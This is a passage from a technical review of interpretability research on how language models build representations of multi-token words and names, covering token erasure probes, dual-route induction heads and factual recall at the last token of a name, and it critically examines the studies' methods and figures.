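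Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each step along the word. In five-piece words, corrupting all the middle positions together did 1.6 times as much damage as the summed damage from corrupting each one alone, which suggests that the others can partly compensate when one is corrupted. Most of the final similarity still survived. The last piece can presumably also attend directly to the first, as the head that Lad and colleagues found seems to do.

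The middle positions may pass on more than copies of the first piece. Mehta and colleagues found that models often assemble partial words before the whole one, and they argue that the inner lexicon includes these partial words as intermediate units. That would fit the relays, but Busigin and Pinter did not identify what the middle vectors contained.

Relays also make longer phrases harder to test. In "big red car", information about "big" could reach "car" through "red", even if researchers blocked attention from "car" to "big".

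### Twelve models and two speeds

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. When they replaced the vector at the first piece in successive layers, its influence on the last piece faded within an early window of layers. The MLPs mattered most during that window or just after it.

The models differed in how many layers they needed, and the difference followed how they represent position. GPT-2 and similar models learn a separate vector for each absolute position and add it to the input. Models with rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with distance. The table gives the first layer at which copying the vector at the last piece closed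 at least 80 per cent of the gap:

| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE | GPT-J 6B; Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B; Llama-2-7B; Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | OPT 1.3B and 6.7B; GPT-Neo 1.3B; GPT-2 Large and XL | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise this as one to five layers for models with RoPE and five to ten for models with learned positions. Grouping the models by depth, width, total size, tokenizer or training data does not produce the same split. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training dataset, but copying the vector at the last piece after layer 1 closes 83 per cent of the gap in GPT-J and 4 per cent in GPT-Neo.

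The difference is striking, but GPT-J is also much larger than GPT-Neo, and comparing twelve existing models is not a controlled experiment. Comparing two models trained identically except for their position method would be a better test.

The researchers suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token is adjacent. They have not tested this explanation. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports the part about RoPE by proving that a RoPE head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token. It also identifies such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B.

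The other half is less secure, because Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2, which has learned positions, already attends more to nearby tokens in its first layer. They studied the smallest GPT-2, whereas Busigin and Pinter tested the two largest. A preference for nearby tokens is also less precise than attention to exactly the previous one. Still, GPT-2 does not seem to need several layers before distance can affect its attention. Some other difference might slow it down, such as how selectively its early heads copy information.

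The claim that most of this processing happens in Llama's layer 1 also needs adjusting for other architectures. Lad and colleagues point out that Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel. Its layer 1 MLP therefore can't use what layer 1's attention has just copied; only MLPs in layer 2 or later can. Attention and the MLP can have the same roles in Pythia, but the two steps can't both happen within one layer, as they can in Llama.

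### Is the MLP looking words up?

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP transforms its input continuously, which contradicts Kaplan and colleagues' account of a stored lexicon. To test this, they multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by a factor α between 0 and 4. When they scaled the output at a word's last piece, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. Scaling it at the first piece had almost no effect. They found no threshold or sudden step, and conclude that this rules out a discrete lookup.

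But scaling an output can't reveal how the MLP produced it. Imagine an MLP that works exactly like a dictionary: when it recognises "po|or", it outputs a stored vector v for "poor", and otherwise it outputs nothing. By the time the researchers multiply v by α, the lookup is over. They add αv to the existing vector x, and the sum swings gradually towards v as α grows. If x and v are perpendicular and equally long, then:

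cosine similarity of (x + αv) and v = α / √(1 + α²)

This gives 0 at α = 0, 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 2. The curve is smooth even though the lookup is discrete.

Canonicity is measured at layer 30 rather than straight after the MLP, so a threshold in a later layer could have produced a step. The smooth curve suggests that later layers respond gradually to the size of the MLP's output. But this is uncertain because the published curve is an average, which would smooth out steps that occurred at different values of α for different words.

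One could test for a discrete lookup by mixing the MLP's input for "po|or" with its input for "err|or" in different proportions. With a lookup, the output should jump from one word to the other rather than change gradually.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on whole models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the vectors at the last token of two prompts after the first layer, mixed them in 50 proportions, and ran the remaining layers on each mixture. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output stayed almost constant as the mixture shifted, then jumped, then stayed almost constant again. With similar prompts, or in untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps reflect all the layers after the first rather than one particular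 MLP, so they aren't evidence for a lexicon. But they show that changing the input can reveal sharp transitions that scaling an output would miss.

A smooth response to changes in the input would not settle the dispute either, because the standard account of MLPs as memories isn't discrete. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of an MLP as:

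y = Σ ReLU(x · k(n)) · v(n) + b

Each k(n) is a pattern that the MLP compares with its input x, and v(n) is the vector it adds when the pattern matches. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a better match adds more of v(n). The last term, b, is a constant. In one 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 patterns in a layer, so the layer's output mixed many v(n) in different amounts. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that scored highest under the layer's total output did not score highest under any individual v(n).

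The choice of words is better evidence against a simple lookup than the scaling experiment. The tokenizer normally turns "poor" into one token, so "po" followed by "or" would rarely have appeared in training. The model is unlikely to have learned a separate entry for that pair, yet it rebuilds the word well. It probably uses something more general, such as learned information about how each piece is spelled. That information could still lead to a stored representation of "poor", so retrieval and composition may both be involved.

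### Words that have no token of their own

Most of these experiments present a word in isolation, but Busigin and Pinter also put split words into sentences from Wikipedia. They trained a linear probe on the vector at the last piece after layer 2 to predict whether canonicity would end up in the highest or lowest fifth, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. A probe trained only on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Much of the information about whether the model will succeed is therefore present by layer 2, in ordinary text as well as in isolation.

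The probe might partly recognise word pieces that often appear in failed splits. Several of the failed splits the researchers list end in a single letter, such as "show|n" and "media|n". Even if no whole word appears in both training and testing, the probe can still learn that a final "n" predicts failure. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the probe detects a completed combination.

The study's most important limit is that every word in it also exists as a single token, because measuring canonicity requires comparison with that token's vector. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such token, so the model normally sees them split. It may have seen the pieces of "unhappiness" together many times, so it could depend more on memory for that word than for "po|or". Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their two stages apply to words without a single token.

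Low canonicity doesn't prove failure either, because a model could represent a split word in a different direction from the single token and still use it correctly later. "Red car" has no single-token version, so a test of whether its last vector represents the whole phrase needs a different standard.

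## Token erasure: the parts become harder to read as the whole forms

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for a sign of combination that doesn't require a single-token version of the word or phrase. At first, a simple probe can recover "Star" from the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars", as they expected, but within a few layers it can no longer recover "Star" or even "Wars". They call this token erasure and interpret it as evidence of a process that turns groups of tokens into words and names.

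### Probes for neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe is a matrix P that turns the vector at position t after layer l into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = P(l, i) · x(t, l)

The offset i determines which token the probe predicts. It is 0 for the current token, −1 for the previous one and 1 for the next one. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and each offset from −3 to 1, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

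Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only the 5,063 prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other tokens in the same prompts. On their website, they place the drop at around layer 10.

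The same thing happened at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, such as "inter|mitt|ent", and at the ends of names in the same articles. The Wikipedia names are a useful check because the CounterFact prompts are short and follow templates. The results for Llama-3-8b were similar.

The count of 80,606 multi-token words seems high for a sample of about 256,000 tokens, since at two or more tokens each they would take up more than 161,000 of them. The researchers separated words at spaces, which would leave commas and full stops attached. So many of these "words" may be an ordinary word plus a punctuation mark, with the probe reading from the punctuation mark. The results for names don't have this problem.

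In ordinary Pile text, the current and previous tokens also become harder to read from layer to layer, but only gradually. At the ends of names, accuracy falls earlier and more steeply. Feucht and colleagues argue that this is not because the probes had seen too few names in training. If it were, the first and middle tokens of names should show the same steep drop, but any drop there was much milder. They also found that the word sequences in the names were no rarer in the probes' training text than the other test sequences.

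When the subject was a single token, the probes could still recover the token before it almost every time. So the end of a name doesn't by itself make the previous token unreadable. It seems to matter that the previous token belongs to the name. The comparison isn't perfect, because the word before a name is often a common one such as "of", which is easier to guess than "Star".

### Scoring a sequence

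Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score that can be applied to any sequence of tokens. They write δ(t, i) for the drop in the probability that the probes give to the correct token, between layer 1 and layer 9. If the probe at "Wars" gives "Star" a probability of 0.9 after layer 1 and 0.2 after layer 9, the drop is 0.7. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, the erasure score is:

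ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The first term adds the last token's drop in readability at its own position. For each position t in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before t (i = −1 and i = −2). It adds a drop if the token to recover lies inside the sequence and subtracts it if the token comes before the sequence. The subtraction lowers the score of a sequence that is only the end of a longer name, such as "g|ary" in "Cal|g|ary".

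Here is the calculation for "Star Wars" in "the movie Star Wars", treating each word as one token. The drops are invented.

| Position of the probe | Token to recover | Inside the sequence? | Drop | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars | Wars | Yes | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wars | Star | Yes | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Wars | movie | No | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Star | movie | No | 0 | 0 |
| Star | the | No | 0.1 | −0.1 |

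The contributions add up to 1.35, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.27.

That looks low for a name that the probes have nearly lost, but a two-token sequence can't do much better. Only two of its five terms are inside the sequence, and a probability can't fall by more than 1, so their largest possible total is 2. Dividing by 5 gives 0.4. The score can go higher only if some outside drops are negative, which means that earlier words became easier to read. In general, a sequence of two or more tokens has 2n − 2 inside terms, so the limit without help from outside is:

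(2n − 2) / (2n + 1)

This gives 0.57 for three tokens and 0.67 for four. The formula therefore favors longer phrases, and "red car" has only two tokens, the minimum for a multi-token phrase.

Some published scores exceed these limits. For example, "storm" is listed as a two-token sequence with a score of 0.716, or 3.58 before the division. At least 1.58 of that must come from earlier words becoming easier to read, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean there was much erasure inside the sequence. Some of the listed lengths may also be wrong. "Royal Navy" appears as three tokens in Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary of 128,000 tokens should cover it with two.

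### What the score finds

To build a list of candidate words and phrases, Feucht and colleagues scored every possible sequence in a document. They accepted the highest-scoring one, then the next highest that didn't overlap with it, and so on until they had covered the whole text. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they kept the multi-token sequences that came up more than once:

| Model | Sequences recovered | Share that are words | Share that are names | Share of all words and names recovered |
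| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 1,808 | 30.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% of each |
| Llama-3-8b | 892 | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% or less |

The researchers add the two shares for Llama-2-7b and report that 44.9 per cent of its sequences are words or names. This sum may count some sequences twice, since "Kuwait" is both a word and a name. The figure also needs a chance baseline, because a random selection of short sequences would include some words and names too.

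Recall, the share of all multi-token words and names that the method recovered, is very low. This is partly because a sequence must come up twice, which excludes every word that occurs only once. The method also misses many words it could have found. Using layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 hardly changed the share of recovered sequences that were words, but recall fell to about 0.3 per cent or less.

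The score is harder to interpret for Llama-3-8b. Probes on this model show the same drop at the ends of words and names, but only about 5 per cent of the sequences the method recovers are words or names. The others include "gold medalists", "by per capita income", "its population was" and "External links". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a larger vocabulary needs to store fewer split words and stores longer expressions instead. That is possible, but many of these sequences are stock phrases from Wikipedia, and the meaning of "its population was" follows from its words. For Llama-2-7b, one of the highest scores went to a row of 72 equals signs. The score may be detecting text that was very common in the training data, whether or not the model represents it as a unit.

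### Hard to read doesn't mean gone

Feucht and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that token information "disappears" from these vectors. On their website, they wrote that it becomes "less recoverable", which is closer to what the probes can show.

A single linear probe applies the same linear map at every position to recover the previous token. Suppose the vector at "Wars" no longer encodes "Star" as the previous word and instead represents Star Wars as a film. The first word can still be inferred from this vector, but only by a probe that has learned how that title begins. The typical name in the test never occurred in the probes' training text, so they couldn't have learned this. A probe trained only on the ends of names might do better, but it would have the same difficulty with names it hadn't seen.

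A probe may also fail to detect a component that is still in a vector if the model has added enough other information to it. Early MLPs add facts about a person or thing at the end of its name, and Feucht and colleagues note that erasure happens at roughly the same depth. Erasure is therefore weak evidence for composition, because adding a large vector to "Star" and "Wars" could produce a similar drop in probe accuracy even if the result were a plain sum.

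There is better evidence that the parts survive in some form. Kaplan and colleagues could regenerate most split words with Patchscopes at layers 5 to 7, which lie within the range that the erasure score covers. The two studies used different words, so they don't show that a model can spell out the same words that the probes fail to read. But a vector can evidently contain enough for a model that has learned thousands of spellings to reconstruct a word's pieces, even though linear probes, which haven't learned those spellings, generally do badly on such vectors.

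Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a model starts from random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last token is zero. They also compared 100,000 prompts with each other, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions (vectors within 0.000001 of each other) in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

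So the vectors at "Wars" in "Star Wars" and "Clone Wars" should differ, and strictly speaking, neither has lost the first word. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information, the information is still there. But the theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, which hasn't learned to use the difference. It guarantees that the vectors differ, but not that they differ enough for later layers to use.

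The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors at all positions. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one produces the observed vector, then uses that token to find the second, and so on. It recovered every token of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, but it recovers "Star" from the vector at "Star", where nobody doubts that the information exists. The researchers leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at every position, and treats recovery as a problem that has one correct answer but is hard to solve efficiently.

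### Two ways to copy a word

If the vector at the end of a word represents the whole word and no longer its pieces, a model would need another source for the exact wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied how models copy text from earlier in a prompt and found evidence for two separate routes.

Researchers already knew about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. When a text contains "the window" and later reaches "the" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "window" and makes "window" more likely as the next token. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and they looked for a second type, concept induction heads, that would copy a whole word or name at once.

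The tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers built prompts from some random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the last of the repeated random tokens, the model should predict "w". The researchers copied one head's output at that position into a run where the first half of the prompt was different, and measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that carries only the next token shouldn't make "ax" more likely. Some heads did, and the largest effects were at least three times as big for names as for sequences of random tokens.

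The two types of head attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "window|p|ane", its token heads attend mostly to "window" and its concept heads mostly to "ane", the last token. Heads that contributed more to copying concepts tended to attend more to the ends of names, though the correlation was moderate (0.44). Some heads attended to both places.

The researchers then removed each type in turn by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. The model had to continue a list of ten words, for example by translating another list or copying it:

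| Task in Llama-2-7b | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads had a less clear effect.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have copied. It left out "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact, equivalent form. The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. When the researchers copied the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

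These experiments are good evidence that later computation uses what is stored near the end of a word. They are slightly weaker evidence about the last position itself, because the researchers removed whole heads and didn't block attention to that position alone. They also suggest that erasure need not harm the model, because the vector at "Star" still contains "Star" and token heads can read it there when exact wording matters. In those cases the last position isn't sufficient, or at least the model doesn't rely on it alone.

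The result for English words complicates this division of labour, because even without its main token heads, the model could still produce the first token of the next word in the list. For "pea|coat", a concept head that attends to "coat" would have to supply enough information for the model to output "pea". That would be consistent with the vector at "coat" identifying the whole word and later layers turning it into tokens. But some of the words may have been single tokens, and the remaining token heads may have helped.

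In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the same heads to read the vectors at the ends of words in Llama-2-7b. They added up the fixed matrices (W in the equation for attention) of the 80 strongest concept heads and applied the total to the vectors. They tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, whose result should be closest to Beijing. The transformation raised accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent.

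The token heads' matrices worked better for spelling and word forms, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. So the last token's vector contains information about a word's written form as well as its meaning, and the model has heads that can extract either. The arithmetic doesn't show that the earlier pieces of a split word can be read from that vector, because it depends only on properties of the whole word.

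### Should "red" become unreadable at "car"?

Feucht and colleagues expected erasure in lexical items, which function as single units of meaning. The meaning of "patrolling" doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling", so a model has to store it somewhere. Idioms are similar. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) found that in Gemma 2-2B, all the processing between tokens took place in the first three layers, mostly at the idiom's final tokens. Those results show where the model combines an idiom's words, but not whether the words become harder to read.

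A model doesn't need to store "red car" as a unit, because the phrase's meaning follows from "red" and "car". If erasure occurs only when a model retrieves a stored unit, probes at "car" should recover "red" about as well as they recover any previous word. But erasure might occur whenever a model turns words into meanings. The vector at "car" could then represent the colour without recording whether the previous word was "red" or "crimson". "Red" would become harder to read even though the phrase is an ordinary combination, and a probe for the word could fail at the same layer where a probe for the colour succeeds.

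The published evidence comes from phrases that happened to get high scores. One is "low bass", which scored 0.415 in Llama-2-7b, the third-highest score in a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk. It seems to be two tokens long, so its score is above the limit of 0.4, and some of that score must come from earlier words becoming easier to read. The full phrase is "low bass notes", so the method also left out the head noun. "Gold medalists", which scored 0.458 in Llama-3-8b, is a complete phrase, but "medalists" is split into pieces, so some of the erasure may come from joining those pieces and have nothing to do with "gold".

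These examples show that the score also picks out phrases with predictable meanings. They don't show how often ordinary phrases undergo erasure, because the lists contain only the highest-scoring phrases. Feucht and colleagues report no separate measurement for adjective-noun pairs, and they leave open what happens with invented names, which a model can't have stored.

A direct test would compare how well probes recover "red" at "cars" in "she sold two red cars" and in "when the light is red cars stop", where the words are adjacent but don't form a phrase. A steeper drop in probe accuracy in the first sentence would suggest that combining the words causes erasure. If the drop were the same in both, information about the colour might still have reached "cars", but detecting it would take a different probe.

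## Named entities: facts gathered at the last token of a name

Names, unlike ordinary phrases, let researchers test whether a model connects a phrase with something it learned in training. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" means basketball, so a model that correctly completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" must have made that connection. Researchers can look for the layers where it forms and the position that supplies the answer.

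### Damaging a name and repairing one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced such facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They first run the model normally and save every vector. Then they run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the name, so that "Seattle" becomes less likely. Finally they repeat the noisy run but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. The indirect effect of that vector is:

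indirect effect = P(Seattle with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected just before a prediction. But the earlier site at the end of the name was a discovery by Meng and colleagues.

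Restoring a single vector at "Needle" recovers almost half of what the noise destroyed, which is good evidence that the model uses that vector. It's less clear whether the vector is sufficient on its own. The other tokens of the name stay noisy throughout, and later positions can still attend to them, so the remaining loss may come from interference by that noise rather than from information the vector lacks.

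Restoring only MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Holding attention at its noisy values produced no such change. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to add something to the vector at "Needle" that the answer depends on, and vectors from higher layers already contain it.

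*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing in GPT-J and found a similar pattern, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last token of the name. The paper suggests that this early attention recognises the name and joins its tokens, and that recalling facts is a separate process in which attention matters little.

### Measuring how much a vector knows about its subject

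Geva and colleagues looked at what these vectors contain, using CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J). For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about it and removed common words and word pieces, which left a list of related tokens. They then applied the logit lens to a vector and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the percentage of those 50 tokens that are on the subject's list.

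At the last token of "Iron Man", in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Across all subjects, the rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50, and in the middle and upper layers it was much higher than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt.

| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
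| Average of the name's input vectors | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| Best single input vector in the name | 19.3 | 28.6 |
| Last token of the name, upper layers | near 50 | near 50 |

The average is a weak baseline because mixing several input vectors can hide what each one contains. The best single token is a fairer comparison, and it already gets more than halfway to 50 in GPT-J. Some of the remaining rise may come from the logit lens, which works less well in early layers. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

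The name "attributes rate" also slightly overstates what the rate measures. It measures how many related words the vector points to, and not all of these are facts about the person named. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To find the source of the related words, Geva and colleagues set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs to zero at the last token of the name, ten layers at a time. Removing early MLPs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88 per cent, while removing attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed similar trends, so the early MLPs are the main source of subject enrichment.

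The vector at "Man" may still depend on "Iron", even though turning off ten attention blocks has little effect. The other blocks can still bring in information from the first word. For some names, the last token alone also suggests many of the right words.

### When the model reads the name

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find which layers carry information from a name to the end of the prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to predict "Apple" at the position of "by". Blocking that position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about ownership reaches "by" first, and information from the name arrives later, when the vector at the name's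 last token already encodes many related words.

They also checked which positions supply the answer itself. They counted a fact as extracted if, in at least one layer, the token that attention's output at the end of the prompt favoured most was the one the model went on to predict. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, and blocking attention from the end of the prompt changed the figure as follows:

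| Positions blocked | Facts extracted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% |
| Last token of the name | 37.7% |
| Whole name | 30.2% |
| All except the end of the prompt and the last token of the name | 44.4% |
| All except the end of the prompt | 32.9% |

Blocking only the last token of the name caused a drop of 30.5 points, about 80 per cent of the 38-point drop from blocking the whole name. This is unusually direct evidence that the model uses information from this position in particular, though the earlier tokens may account for some of the remaining 20 per cent. Even with the whole name blocked, attention extracted the answer for about 30 per cent of the prompts, perhaps because some information about the name had already moved to other positions. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that attention knockout can miss information that moved in earlier layers.

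Under the logit lens, the extracted token ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the end of the name, so attention has to pick out "Apple" from many other candidates. Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention heads themselves. For 30 per cent of the extracted facts in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's fixed matrix already linked a token of the name to the answer.

Enrichment still matters for this step. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention blocks the name's vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. They did this at every token of the name, so the result alone doesn't show that the last token has a special role.

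### Joining a name and knowing who it is

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) separated joining the tokens of a name from recalling facts about the person. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

They removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to identify an athlete's sport. For two-token names, they could remove the MLP in layer 1 and attention at the surname from layer 2 onwards with little effect. In the simplified model, attention in layers 0 and 1 adds the first name's input vector to the vector at the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 transform that sum, and a linear probe can then read the sport from the result. With these five MLPs, the simplified model identified the sport with 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of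 athletes.

So the first step is close to a plain sum, and it needs no knowledge of who Michael Jordan is. The second step has to respond to the combination. Nanda and colleagues point out that "Adam Smith" means something very different from "Adam Driver" or "Will Smith". Suppose that a model scored people as actors by adding one number for the first name and another for the surname. Let the two actors score 1 and the economist 0. Then:

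score(Will Driver) = score(Adam Driver) + score(Will Smith) − score(Adam Smith) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2

The model would be more confident about Will Driver, a name that may not have been in its training data, than about either real actor. It needs a non-linear step to get all four names right, and for athletes that step happens in the early MLPs at the last token.

This is much better evidence for composition than token erasure, because the parts can't supply the fact separately. The evidence is less clear for individual athletes, because a probe could identify the sport better than chance even from the input vectors, and a distinctive surname may be enough on its own. Nanda and colleagues therefore compared neuron activity for "Michael Jordan" with activity for names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith", which isolates the response to the combination of first name and surname.

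Nanda and colleagues hoped to explain how the MLPs look up an athlete's sport and largely failed. One hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later ones match the code to a sport. If so, during the scrambling a probe shouldn't get better at predicting the sport of athletes it wasn't trained on. But it improved steadily through layers 2 to 4, so there is no clean boundary between the two stages. No single layer or small set of neurons performs the lookup either. The researchers suggest treating the early MLPs as a large table that gives a known name its own vector, much as the input matrix does for a single token.

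The experiment tests one model on one question with three possible answers, and every name belongs to a real athlete, so the conclusions about other kinds of facts are extrapolations.

### Do newer models do the same?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models and concluded that in the Qwen family, early attention contributes more to factual recall than early MLPs do. If that were right, the roles of attention and MLPs found in GPT-2 and Pythia would not be general.

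The conclusion rests partly on causal tracing. Restoring early attention outputs at the last token of the subject had a large effect in Qwen models, and a much smaller one in most GPT and Llama models. But Choe and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they restored clean vectors while keeping one kind of block in its noisy state. They chose the layers where each block's effects were most concentrated:

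| Model | Effect lost without clean attention | Effect lost without clean MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about ten times as much as on attention, and its results are similar to Llama's. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when they disable one layer. So they set whole blocks to zero over five layers and measured a looser attributes rate that also accepts words similar in meaning to those on the list. Removing early attention from Qwen then did substantial damage. This shows that early attention matters in Qwen, but it doesn't show that the MLPs matter less.

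The results don't divide neatly by model family either. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong early attention effect, Llama-3.2-3B lost most when its early attention was removed, and a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, tokenizers, and vocabulary sizes, but none of these explained the pattern.

The two tests may be measuring different steps. If early attention assembles the name and the MLPs recall facts about it, restoring attention's output would help a great deal, but recall would still collapse without the MLPs. One control seems to count against this explanation. Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, which have nothing to join, and the early attention effect in Qwen remained. However, a position can also attend to itself, so restoring attention's clean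 output may resupply token information that the noise had damaged. They didn't test that possibility.

The claim that attention replaces MLPs in Qwen looks too strong. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including Qwen, and found the main early effect in the MLPs at the last token of the subject. Qwen also had an early attention effect, but it was secondary. Early attention still seems more important in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL.

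Two of the four models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. They have no causal mask, so the vector at "Space" can draw on "Needle" and vice versa. They could gather a name at its first token, but the strongest early effect was still at the last. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen, whose weights it started from, but LLaDA showed it too. The effect was weaker and more spread out in both than in the other two models, which suggests that the causal mask strengthens the last-token effect but is not its only cause.

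*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two-step sequence in LLaDA-8B. Restoring only the attention output of layer 0 or only the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 was not enough, but restoring both had an effect of 0.943, about the same as restoring everything in the early layers (0.936).

### What the last token leaves out

A vector can contain facts about a person without containing the exact name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name the vector contains. They took the vector at the last token of a name in a news sentence and gave it to the same model as input, together with one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

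The best models, including Phi-2, reproduced up to 65 per cent of names. When the original sentence was also available, Phi-2 reached 93 per cent because it could copy the name. Most names were two or three tokens long, and a name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its length. Common names behaved almost as if they were single tokens in the vocabulary, but the model needed the sentence to reproduce rare ones.

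In one failure, the model produced "Yangon", the city's current name, from the vector for "Rangoon". This answer keeps what the name refers to and loses only the wording, which fits the findings on token erasure. In two other failures, the model also lost part of the identity, turning "M. Waugh" into "J. Waugh" and "Alba Berlin", a basketball club, into "Berlin".

A single vector can hold the full wording of almost any name of reasonable length. Morand and colleagues showed this by training vectors from random noise to make the model write the name. They suggest that models don't usually store the full wording at the last token because they can copy it from the text when needed.

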